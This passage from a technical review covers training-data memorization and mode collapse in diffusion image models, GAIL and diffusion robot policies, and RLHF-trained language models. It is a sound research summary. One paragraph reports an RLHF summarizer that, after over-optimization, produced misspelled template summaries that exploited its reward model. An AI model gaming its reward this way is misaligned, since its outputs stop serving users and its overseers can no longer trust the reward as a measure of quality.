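Dividing copies by prompts gives rates from 0.03% to 62%, but none of these is the chance that an ordinary user gets a copy. The random captions came from a part of the training set that the model saw again in its last rounds of training, where a typical image had about 11 duplicates. The attack with 350,000 captions generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in all, but excluded any caption for which fewer than 10 pictures were nearly identical. That rule misses images the model copies only occasionally, and Yarkoni and colleagues found some that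 appeared just once. According to Sharma and Martiniani, 94 of the 109 copies met a strict limit on pixel distance, and the rest were identified by eye.

Kim and colleagues' account explains why the third attack works. If a caption singles out one training image, the model can produce a sharp estimate of that image in a single step, while other captions give a blurry one.

Product phrases had the highest yield, but Yarkoni and colleagues counted looser matches. Print-on-demand shops paste thousands of designs onto the same photograph of a T-shirt or rug, and the researchers looked for the reused photograph, whatever design was on it. Of their 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one such photograph. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" returned the face of a real person, although it did not specify a person.

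To judge how often this happens by accident, they searched 1.8 million prompts from Stable Diffusion users and found that 818, or about one in 2,200, contained their phrases. Among 7.13 million prompts from users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, about one in 560 did. They then ran 35 of the shortest matching prompts through Stable Diffusion v1.4, and 15 reproduced a known template.

Copying is rarer in models without prompts, though it does appear in very large samples. In another early attack that Sharma and Martiniani describe, researchers trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and generated about a million pictures, which included copies of 1,280 training photographs. Gu and colleagues had found no copies with the full training set, but they examined only 10,000 pictures, from a different model.

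### Duplicated images, duplicated captions and newer models

Duplicates in the training set are one of the main causes of copying. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes a controlled test in which a model was trained on all of CIFAR-10, with 64 of the photographs repeated between 2 and 800 times each. Copies of those 64 made up 16,605 of 50,000 outputs, or 33%. The repeats accounted for only about 20% of the training set, so the model produced them even more often than random draws from that set would have.

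To detect memorization, the researchers also calculated a critical noise level for each photograph. The median was 0.137 for held-out photographs and 0.142 for training photographs that appeared once. For photographs that appeared eight or more times, the medians were between 1.04 and 1.43. By this measure, photographs the model trained on once per pass differed little from those it had never trained on.

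In text-to-image models, copying also depends on captions. For *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), researchers searched LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, for groups of duplicated images and gave the model 40 captions from each group. Stable Diffusion v1.4 closely reproduced some of the duplicated images, but only where the captions in the group were also similar. This fits the account by Kim and colleagues, in which copying depends on a very low training error for one pairing of image and caption. A hundred copies with the same caption train the network on that pairing a hundred times as often as a single copy would, whereas different captions spread the training across a hundred pairings. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (2024) compares duplicated captions to keys that retrieve memorized images.

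Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying but does not eliminate it. Stable Diffusion v2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates before training, reproduced almost none of the same groups. When the researchers searched a larger part of the dataset, however, they found other images that it had copied. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 used SSCD to find near-duplicates and removed them to avoid verbatim copies.

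*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) describes a test of Stable Diffusion 3 with 500 prompts that produce copies in earlier versions. Only 32, or about 6%, still produced images with an SSCD similarity above 0.3, a much looser standard than the 0.7 that Kim and colleagues used. But the prompts came from attacks on older models, so the test measures how many of the old copies survive and would miss any images that only Stable Diffusion 3 has memorized.

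Removing near-duplicates may also leave product templates in place, because pictures of the same T-shirt with different designs don't always register as duplicates. Yarkoni and colleagues tried their product phrases on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1. All three reproduced some templates, though less than older models did. In Midjourney, the phrase "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" had once produced nearly exact copies of a shop photograph and now produced close resemblances. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, some templates survived only as traces, such as a person in a recognizable pose.

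The researchers give examples for these models but no rates. The newer models in these tests all date from 2024, so the results provide little evidence about the image generators people use now.

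## How imitation learning rewards resemblance to the demonstrations

Copying is less obviously a fault in robotics than in image generation, because a robot that reproduces an expert's movements is doing roughly what its designers asked. But the designers usually want the robot to finish a task, such as lifting a block, and closely resembling the expert is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

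### Predicting actions and fooling a discriminator

Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed at that moment. It needs only recordings of the expert, so the agent never runs during training. Its main weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake puts the agent in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

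Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), instead trains the agent in the situations its own actions lead to. After each round of attempts, the discriminator trains again to distinguish the agent's moments from the expert's. Its output D for each of the agent's moments sets the reward, commonly −ln(1 − D), and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to collect more reward over a whole attempt.

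In a GAN, the generator can directly use the discriminator's gradient with respect to the pixels. But a robot's actions affect later observations through the physical world, so the agent has to learn by trial and error which actions raise its reward. The benefit is that the reward takes consequences into account, and an agent that has drifted off course can get more reward by returning to where the expert would be. The GAIL objective also rewards randomness in the agent's choices, which keeps it exploring.

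### Details that give the demonstrations away

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) tested GAIL on simulated robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations of each task. They scored the agents by how many of 200 time steps the task spent in a solved state. The agents never received this score during training.

A version of GAIL that ended the agent's attempts early, once they began to look successful, scored about 165 on a task of lifting a red block. Its score fell to about 30 when the researchers added a blue block and a green block that were irrelevant to the task. Behavioural cloning did about as well with or without the extra blocks.

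The discriminator had memorized where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. In a new attempt the blocks started somewhere else, so the discriminator could tell the agent's attempts from the demonstrations whatever the arm did. If the discriminator's output D is 0.05 at every step, the reward is also 0.05 at every step, whether the arm lifts the block or waves about, and the agent has nothing to learn from.

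Two checks support this explanation. GAIL did much better when the researchers started the agent's training attempts from block positions taken from the demonstrations. They also recorded 25 extra demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's values approached 1 for the training demonstrations but stayed below ½ for the extra ones, so it was classifying new expert behaviour as the agent's.

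This discriminator fits the claim about copying well, since it learned from a finite set and scored the known examples highest. But the robot could not reach those scores, because it did not control where the blocks started, and it learned very little. A GAN's generator could have copied the arrangement, because it controls every pixel.

General-purpose regularization is unlikely to fix this, because a discriminator that can locate the red block can also locate the other two. Żołna and colleagues instead used the first ten frames of each demonstration and each attempt, in which the arm has hardly begun the task. Whenever the discriminator could tell these early frames apart with at least 50% accuracy, training reversed its objective on them, so that the discriminator unlearned the features it had used to distinguish them. The resulting agent scored about 180 with the extra blocks present.

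The early frames were not enough on their own. Every discriminator in these comparisons also trained on randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured images, and without those distortions the new method scored only about 10 when the extra blocks were present. The method also requires designers to know which frames contain no information about the task.

### Successes labelled as failures

GAIL labels everything the agent does as non-expert, even when it does the task perfectly. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) argued in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* that these false negatives hold the agent back as it improves.

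The harm would be limited with an ideal discriminator. Suppose the expert always succeeds and successful attempts look the same whoever makes them. When the agent succeeds half the time, the ideal D for a success is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and the reward is 1.1. When the agent always succeeds, D is ½ and the reward is 0.69. The reward for a failed attempt is zero in both cases. The reward for success therefore falls as the agent improves but always stays above the reward for failure.

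In practice, a discriminator trained on few demonstrations can learn quirks of those particular recordings. Once the agent's successes look like the expert's, the discriminator can reduce its loss further only by using these quirks to tell them apart. A success without the quirks may then earn as little reward as a failure.

The experiments used BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows written instructions. In GoToLocal the agent must go to a named object, and in PutNextLocal it must put one object next to another. To measure the damage from false negatives, the researchers used the simulator's record of success to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's training data, which they call oracle filtering. The table gives success rates with full sets of 125,000 and 250,000 demonstrations, about the fewest that behavioural cloning needed to pass 99%, and with 1/64 of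 each set.

| Method | GoToLocal, 1/64 | GoToLocal, full | PutNextLocal, 1/64 | PutNextLocal, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3% | 99.9% | 26.8% | 99.9% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 98.7% | 26.9% | 94.9% |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5% | 99.7% | 66.7% | 97.4% |
| Fake conditioning | 98.9% | 99.8% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Filtering helped greatly with the small sets and only slightly with the full ones. This would be expected if the harm comes from recognizing individual demonstrations, although GAIL also had little room to improve on the full sets.

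Oracle filtering has an unfair advantage because it uses information about which attempts succeeded, and imitation learning is supposed to work without that information. Fake conditioning, the researchers' remedy, doesn't need it. Before an attempt goes to the discriminator as a negative example, the program swaps its instruction for a different one. An agent that correctly walked to the yellow key then appears as one that was told to go to the blue ball and didn't, so the attempt is a valid example of failure. The version in the table adds a second discriminator, which learns to distinguish finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. With this change, resemblance to the expert counts only to the extent that it fits the instruction, and about 2,000 demonstrations of GoToLocal were nearly as useful as 125,000.

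### Dropping strategies and averaging them

Demonstrations often contain more than one way of doing a task. Suppose a robot has to drive round a post, and half of the demonstrations steer left (−1) while the other half steer right (+1). If the agent averages the two, it steers at 0 and hits the post. If it drops one and, for example, always steers left, it has undergone mode collapse but still gets round the post.

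The training objective affects which of these happens. Behavioural cloning often minimizes squared error, which averages 1 for steering at the post and 2 for always going left, so the crash scores better. Under GAIL, always going left scores better. The expert never steers at the post, so an ideal discriminator gives that action a D of zero and no reward. If the agent always goes left, D is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or ⅓, and the reward is 0.41. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the demonstrations, which underlies the discriminator's objective, is 0.22 for always going left and 0.69, the maximum, for hitting the post.

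GAIL does not keep rewarding an agent for always going left, though. When the agent never goes right, the ideal D for going right is 1, so the reward for going right has no upper limit. If the agent switches to always going right, the same problem occurs in reverse. The rewards are equal only when it goes each way half the time. Gradual updates and the bonus for randomness should help it settle on an even split, provided that the discriminator is good enough to detect the missing strategy.

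Copying can also cause an agent to drop some of the expert's strategies. This matters for diffusion policies, which are diffusion models that generate a short sequence of robot actions from the latest camera images. (A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions.) Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* that recordings almost never contain exactly the same situation twice, so each recorded situation comes with one action. A policy that memorizes these pairs will always choose the recorded action in that situation, even if the expert would have done something else the next time.

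One experiment used an artificial task with four equally good strategies in every situation. Three policies each trained on 1,000 recorded actions. The first policy's data covered 1,000 situations with one action each, the second's covered 100 with ten each, and the third's covered ten with 100 each. All three policies memorized their training actions. In a given training situation, the first policy's valid actions all followed the single recorded strategy, while the third policy used all four strategies about equally.

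Two choices by the demonstrator in the same situation follow the same strategy a quarter of the time, while two valid choices by the first policy always do, so the policy's collision ratio is 4. A test that pooled all the situations would miss this collapse, because the recorded strategy varies between situations and all four strategies appear in the pool.

When the data grew to 100,000 recorded actions, the policy trained on one action per situation matched the demonstrator's variety about as well as the others did and almost stopped reproducing training actions. Chew Chia and colleagues say that robotics datasets are usually much sparser, and they recommend asking the demonstrator for several actions from the same state. In a simulation of truck unloading, ten samples from an ordinary policy all produced the same grasp, while ten from a policy trained on several actions per state covered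 three of the four available grasps.

Whether a lost strategy matters depends on what the policy is for. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared policies that sample actions from a learned distribution with policies that predict a single action by regression, using the same network designs on 28 benchmarks. The sampling policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. The researchers also checked whether the sampled actions showed multiple strategies at moments when several choices were equally good. In one task, a robot pushing a T-shaped block could go round it on either side, but all the sampled paths went the same way.

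They then had the robot carry out the average of 64 sampled actions instead of a single one. Success fell only from 97% to 95% at pushing the block, from 99% to 97% in a kitchen simulation, and from 80% to 76% at hanging up a tool. If the samples had been split between left and right, the average should have failed badly, so the policies had probably already settled on one strategy per situation.

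A robot that needs one workable action loses little from this, but the loss is greater when another program chooses among many samples. In the truck simulation, recording several actions per state substantially improved the best of several samples.

### A robot policy as a lookup table

Developers typically train a diffusion policy with over 100 million parameters on only 50 to 200 demonstrations, and they keep training after the loss on held-out data starts to rise. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that this works because the policy in effect finds the training image most like the current one and recalls the action sequence that went with it.

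They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions. To measure copying, they compared the robot's path with the demonstrations:

similarity = 1 − (distance to the nearest demonstration) / (distance between the nearest and second-nearest demonstrations).

An exact replay scores 1, and a path halfway between the two nearest demonstrations scores 0.5. A policy that had learned how reaching depends on the cup's position should therefore score about 0.5 when the cup is midway between two training positions. Instead, the trained policy closely followed one of the neighbouring demonstrations. It also kept to recorded sequences when the researchers slid the cup through an area with no demonstrations or out of the fixed camera's view.

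In one test, a photograph of a cat or a dog replaced the fixed camera's picture, and the robot still carried out a sequence very close to one from training. With unfamiliar images, it tended to repeat the same one or two sequences. The score measures how closely the robot copies a demonstration, not whether it completes the task. In two of seven disturbed scenes, the policy reproduced the wrong demonstration.

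If the policy works like a lookup table, an actual lookup table should do as well. He and colleagues built one as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the two camera images and the position of the robot's hand into a list of numbers. It trains by pulling together the lists for two distorted versions of the same moment and pushing apart the lists for different moments.
2. The program stores the list for every recorded moment.
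3. At run time, it finds the stored list most similar to the current one and plays the actions that followed in that recording.
4. If nothing stored is similar enough, the robot does something safe instead.

On the real robot, in scenes like those used in training, the encoder-based lookup table and the diffusion policy both succeeded 100% of the time. A simpler table that compared images pixel by pixel succeeded 63.3% of the time, so much depends on how the program measures similarity between scenes. The encoder-based table took about 0.009 seconds to choose its actions, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy, and needed 45.5 megabytes instead of 5.3 gigabytes. These results come from one small task, and He and colleagues acknowledge in a later workshop version that the table probably won't scale well to large datasets.

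### When copying is useful

He and colleagues argue that copying is a strength here. Camera images vary far more than the movements a robot needs, so a recorded movement is often the right response to a new image. The robot also looks again after each short sequence and can switch to a different recording, so it can react to changes without producing a new movement.

They also argue that overfitting is necessary, because when they stopped training at the lowest held-out loss, the policy still made large errors on the actions it was trained on. This shows that the policy needed more training to be accurate, but not that it had to replay recordings.

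*Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the 2026 version of the study, compared three policies on the same data. The diffusion policy memorized. ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions with a transformer, interpolated between demonstrations but performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a general robot model with extensive pretraining, also interpolated and performed well in unfamiliar scenes, though the accompanying slides by He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe a mix of interpolation and memorization there. Having few demonstrations therefore did not force a policy to copy them.

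A larger test suggests that blending demonstrations works better than replaying one. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Their program finds the 13 recorded moments most similar to the current one, each from a different demonstration, and carries out a weighted average of the actions that followed. It succeeded 91.7% of the time without training a policy, compared with 78.6% when replaying only the nearest demonstration.

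Too much blending brings back the problem of the post. *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, a 2026 paper, describes a policy computed directly from the nearest demonstrations, with a setting that controls how much it blends them. At low values, the policy reproduces memorized actions, and at high values it smooths them too much.

Grachev and colleagues ran the same tasks with nine publicly available models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Six of the nine beat the retrieval program, with success rates of up to 97.7%. When the researchers changed conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting or the wording of the instruction, the program beat seven of the nine.

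They also checked for copying by measuring how close each model's actions were to the nearest training actions, compared with held-out human actions. For the eight models they could compare, the typical squared distance was 0.62 to 0.99 times that for the held-out human actions, so by this standard all eight copied to some degree.

Averaging could produce the same result, however. If each demonstration is the right movement plus random jitter of the hand, the squared distance between two demonstrations is, on average, twice the squared distance between a demonstration and the right movement. A model that had learned the right movement perfectly would get a ratio of roughly 0.5 without copying any demonstration, so ratios between 0.62 and 0.99 can't distinguish copying from averaging.

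LIBERO also favours retrieval because it has many demonstrations of each task. With only a tenth of them, the program's success rate fell from 91.7% to 77.4%. The altered versions of the tasks mostly require the same movements as the originals, so a robot can pass them by reusing movements from the demonstrations. The retrieval program would fail a task that needed a movement not in the demonstrations, however well it recognized the scene.

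## How a preference for typical answers narrows a model's outputs

Unlike a discriminator, which trains on reference examples and so scores resemblance to them by design, a reward model learns only which of two answers people prefer. But if people tend to prefer the more familiar answer, training a chatbot on their choices makes its most common answers even more common. The size of this effect depends partly on the KL penalty, which discourages the trained model from moving far from an earlier version of itself.

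### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has the following objective. For a given prompt, π_ref(y) is the probability that the earlier model, the reference, gives answer y. The trained model's probability is π(y), and the reward is r(y). Training looks for the π that maximizes

(average of r(y) over answers from π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

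The solution takes a few lines. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers from π, and r(y) equals β·log e^(r(y)/β), so the objective is

−β × (average of log [π(y) / (π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β))]).

The terms π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) don't usually add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The distribution π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. The objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Training can't change Z, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*.

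For any two answers, Z cancels, so their odds under the optimum are their reference odds times e^(reward difference/β). A reward difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.6 when β is 1, and by 148 when β is 0.1. If the rewards are equal, the factor is 1, so equally rewarded answers stay as varied at the optimum as they were in the reference model. Any narrowing must come from differences in reward, although tiny differences are enough when β is small.

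Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that needs no separate reward model, has the same optimum. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. A comparison between two answers depends only on the difference in their rewards, so Z cancels again. DPO uses the first term as the reward and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

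### Five equally good answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preferences include a taste for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They cite findings from psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that easily processed statements seem truer. They model the reward as

r(y) = true value of y + α·log π_ref(y) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt,

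where α is the strength of the bias. The last term cancels when the probabilities are renormalized. In the formula for the optimum, e^(α·log π_ref(y)/β) is just π_ref(y) to the power α/β, so

π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(true value/β).

The power 1 + α/β is the sharpening exponent. It exceeds 1 whenever α is positive and grows as the KL penalty weakens. Among answers with the same true value, it alone determines how their proportions change.

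Suppose a request for a joke has five equally good answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. The table shows the optimum when α is 0.57, one of Zhang and colleagues' estimates.

| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening exponent | 1 | 1.57 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Joke A | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Joke B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
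| Joke C | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Joke D | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Joke E | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.00002 |
| Self-collision probability | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

At a β of 0.1, the model tells joke A 96% of the time, even though the raters consider all the jokes equally good on their merits. Its collision ratio relative to the reference model is 3.5.

The bias also means that a better but unusual answer needs a larger advantage in quality to become common. Suppose joke E is the funniest. To become as common as joke A, it needs an advantage in true value of (α + β)·log 5. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of comparisons, the odds that a rater picks one answer over another are e^(reward difference). With β at 0.1 and no bias, the required advantage is 0.16, so E catches up if raters judging purely on merit would pick it over A 54% of the time. With an α of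 0.57, they would have to pick it 75% of the time.

This is mode collapse toward the reference model's most probable answer. The derivation does not require that answer to appear in any training document. Whether preference training also leads models to reproduce existing text is a separate question.

### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They calculated each response's average log-probability per token under a base model, then tested how well the difference within each pair predicted which response the raters had found more helpful.

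The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair won about 59% of the time. On all 28,283 pairs, after adjustment for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

On four other preference datasets, five smaller base models assigned the preferred response a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness scores, so the more probable responses may simply have been better. The preferences in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people.

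Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers may differ in quality. One may be clearer, better organized or free of typos, and clean prose is usually more probable than garbled prose. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect a preference for quality rather than typicality. If so, the formula would overstate the narrowing among equally good answers, because raters who like probable answers only for their clarity would have no reason to favour joke A over four equally clear jokes.

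A larger problem is that the regression estimated α using the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. If two answers of 100 tokens each have averages that differ by 0.1 nats, the regression implies that their rewards differ by 0.57 × 0.1, or 0.057. Their total log-probabilities differ by 10 nats, so the derivation with the same α gives a difference of 0.57 × 10, or 5.7.

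The derivation matches the regression on 100-token answers only if α is 0.0057. At a β of 0.1, the sharpening exponent is then 1.057 instead of 6.7, and the probability of joke A rises only from 0.40 to 0.41. Raising it to 0.96 would take a β of 0.001. The table as it stands therefore applies only to answers about one token long, such as a number or a short name. Zhang and colleagues report extreme narrowing on a question with short answers. When they asked directly for the name of a US state, 95% of the answers were California and 4.8% were Texas. But this result doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from the raters' taste.

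The derivation also uses one reference model for two purposes. The typicality estimates come from base models, but the KL penalty usually refers to the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a language model learns to imitate example answers. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) defines the penalty this way. With two different models, the optimum is the product of the fine-tuned model's probability, the base model's probability raised to the power α/β, and the factor for true value. It still favours answers that are likely under the base model, but it is no longer a sharpened version of either model.

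Language models now do much of the judging that human raters once did, but it is less clear that they share the raters' bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of their training. Each model compared 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family. The researchers measured how the model's choices depended on each story's predictability, adjusting for length.

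Near an even split, an α of 0.57 means that each additional nat per token of predictability raises a response's chance of being preferred by about 14 percentage points. When asked which story was better, the OLMo-2 models favored the more predictable one by 5 to 7 points per nat, while the Zephyr models favored the less predictable one by 2 to 8 points. Only the result for the OLMo-2 base model was clearly different from zero. Further training barely changed the models' preference for predictable stories, but the study used only ten writing prompts and could not rule out a shift of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

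The trained models failed differently when asked which story was more creative. They no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one Zephyr model chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Training a generator against that judge would reward scrambled text, which is very far from typical text.

### Whether narrowed models look like sharpened ones

Several observations suggest that typicality bias is not the whole explanation. Raising probabilities to a power makes likely answers more likely but never changes their ranking, so typicality bias alone would leave a chatbot with the same top answers as its base model, which does not fit these observations.

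The 2022 forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* was an influential early description of the problem. It compared text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, with the base model davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 said there was no one answer, in nearly the same words every time and often with a probability above 99% on each token. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The two models' rankings of the numbers seemed unrelated, although 42 was often a favourite of both.

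The post also describes an attempt to undo the narrowing by raising the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T. If training had only raised every token's probability to the power 1.9, sampling at a temperature of 1.9 would have restored the original variety exactly. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense without first becoming more varied.

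These tests rule out only the simplest version of the theory. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the factor for true value can change the order of the answers, and sharpening whole answers differs from sharpening each token, so a preference for typical text could still have contributed.

The post originally attributed the narrow outputs to RLHF. A correction now says that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had said only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". The observations are therefore good evidence that something in the training after the base model narrowed the outputs, but they can't show that optimizing a reward was the cause.

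The post does describe a summarizer that OpenAI trained with RLHF. After too much optimization against a reward model, it put nearly every summary into the same template, with misspellings such as "postponees". Such misspellings aren't typical of human writing, so a preference for familiar text doesn't explain these summaries. The summarizer had collapsed onto outputs that exploited the reward model.

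The names that models favour in fiction also cast doubt on the idea that training only sharpens the habits of human writers. If it did, the favourites should be names that are already common in human stories. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how different models repeatedly use different names, such as Elara for Google's Gemma. These names belong to a class of phrases that appear orders of magnitude more often in model output than in human text. But Elara may already have been the base model's most likely choice for these particular prompts.

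### Which training stage narrows the outputs

If raters' preferences were the main cause, most of the variety should disappear during preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published versions from every stage of training. They compared 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times.

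One of the 13 is the base model, and the other 12 descend from it by one of three routes:

- **Think** models learn to write out their reasoning before answering. They go through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples from two other AI models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
- **Instruct** models answer directly and go through the same three stages. Their fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
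- **RL-Zero** models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in four ways, always among the 16 answers to one prompt:

- **Semantic diversity** uses a network that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The score is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers, and 0 means that they all have the same meaning.
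- **Lexical diversity** counts the different sequences of one to five tokens, and divides by the number expected from random draws, to correct for length.
- **Logical diversity** uses a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score near 0 means that the answers imply one another, a score near 1 means that they are neutral, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications.
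- **The Vendi score** converts the semantic similarities into an effective number of different answers. If eight answers are identical and the other eight are also identical but completely unlike the first eight, the score is 2.

The table shows how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
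|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

On both longer routes, fine-tuning removed the most, before any preference training. DPO then removed 4 of the Think model's remaining 38 points (about a tenth) and 23 of the Instruct model's remaining 62 (more than a third). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little from the Think model because little was left.

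The paper attributes the difference at fine-tuning to the data, since examples from only two AI models cover a narrower range of answers than examples from many sources. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate that effect, because the two datasets also differed in format and content. The Instruct model's 38% figure is also a net loss, since the model inherited the Think model's narrow outputs and then regained some variety.

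In supervised fine-tuning, the target is the set of example answers, not the base model. Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves a model's variety toward its target's, whether the model starts with more variety or less. If the two source models gave very similar answers, a fine-tuned model that matched them perfectly would have a collision ratio of 1 relative to its target, even though it had lost most of the base model's variety. The source models had been trained further after pretraining, so their outputs could have passed on a preference for typical answers. Karouzos and colleagues did not test this.

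Olmo 3 is also an imperfect test of human typicality bias, because its preference pairs came largely from AI models rather than human raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu that found a different pattern in other models, where supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After preference training, all answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions.

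The stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini collected support the Olmo 3 pattern, though the two researchers measured predictability rather than variety. They scored each family's stories with the other family's base model. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after fine-tuning and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this outside measure, nearly all the change came with fine-tuning. When they scored the stories with each family's own final model instead, the stories continued to become more predictable during DPO.

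### Varied wording, similar meaning

Olmo 3's Think models wrote stories with more varied wording but less varied meaning than the base model's. Lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories' Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, meaning that 16 stories had as much variety as fewer than three distinct ones. Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern of varied phrasing and much the same content across open-ended tasks.

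The rise in lexical diversity is hard to explain by sharpening alone. The sharpening exponent applies to the exact wording of complete answers, so it should favour the most likely phrasing as well as the most likely idea. Some of the rise may reflect a weakness of the base model. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0, and base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures.

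Stories from the final Think and Instruct models were less varied than the base model's, but beat them in more than 97% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The RL-Zero models kept practically all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of their comparisons with it.

Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether the Think models lose diversity because they reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, diversity stayed low on most tasks. They conclude that the collapse comes from what the models learned, not from the format of their answers. But in their detailed results, the final Think model's diversity rose considerably on all three summarization tasks, from 0.16 to 0.32 in one case. The quality of the summaries fell sharply, so the extra variety may have been mostly bad summaries.

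The high diversity of the RL-Zero models fits the formula for the optimum in one way. Their training had no KL penalty, so β was effectively zero, and the optimum puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. But when a program only checks whether an answer is right, all right answers get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor any of them over the others. These models were also much less accurate. They solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model. Training that changed them more might also have narrowed their outputs more.

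Reinforcement learning can narrow outputs even when many answers earn the same reward. On the same mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. Tomihari offers an explanation that doesn't require a typicality bias. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to score every possible next token. When training rewards a sampled token, that token's score also rises in other contexts, in proportion to how closely their features point in the same direction as those of the original context. In two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B, the average cosine similarity between features from different texts was 0.61 and 0.66, so rewarding a token in one context raises its score in many others. Tokens that are already likely gain the most because the model samples them most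 often.

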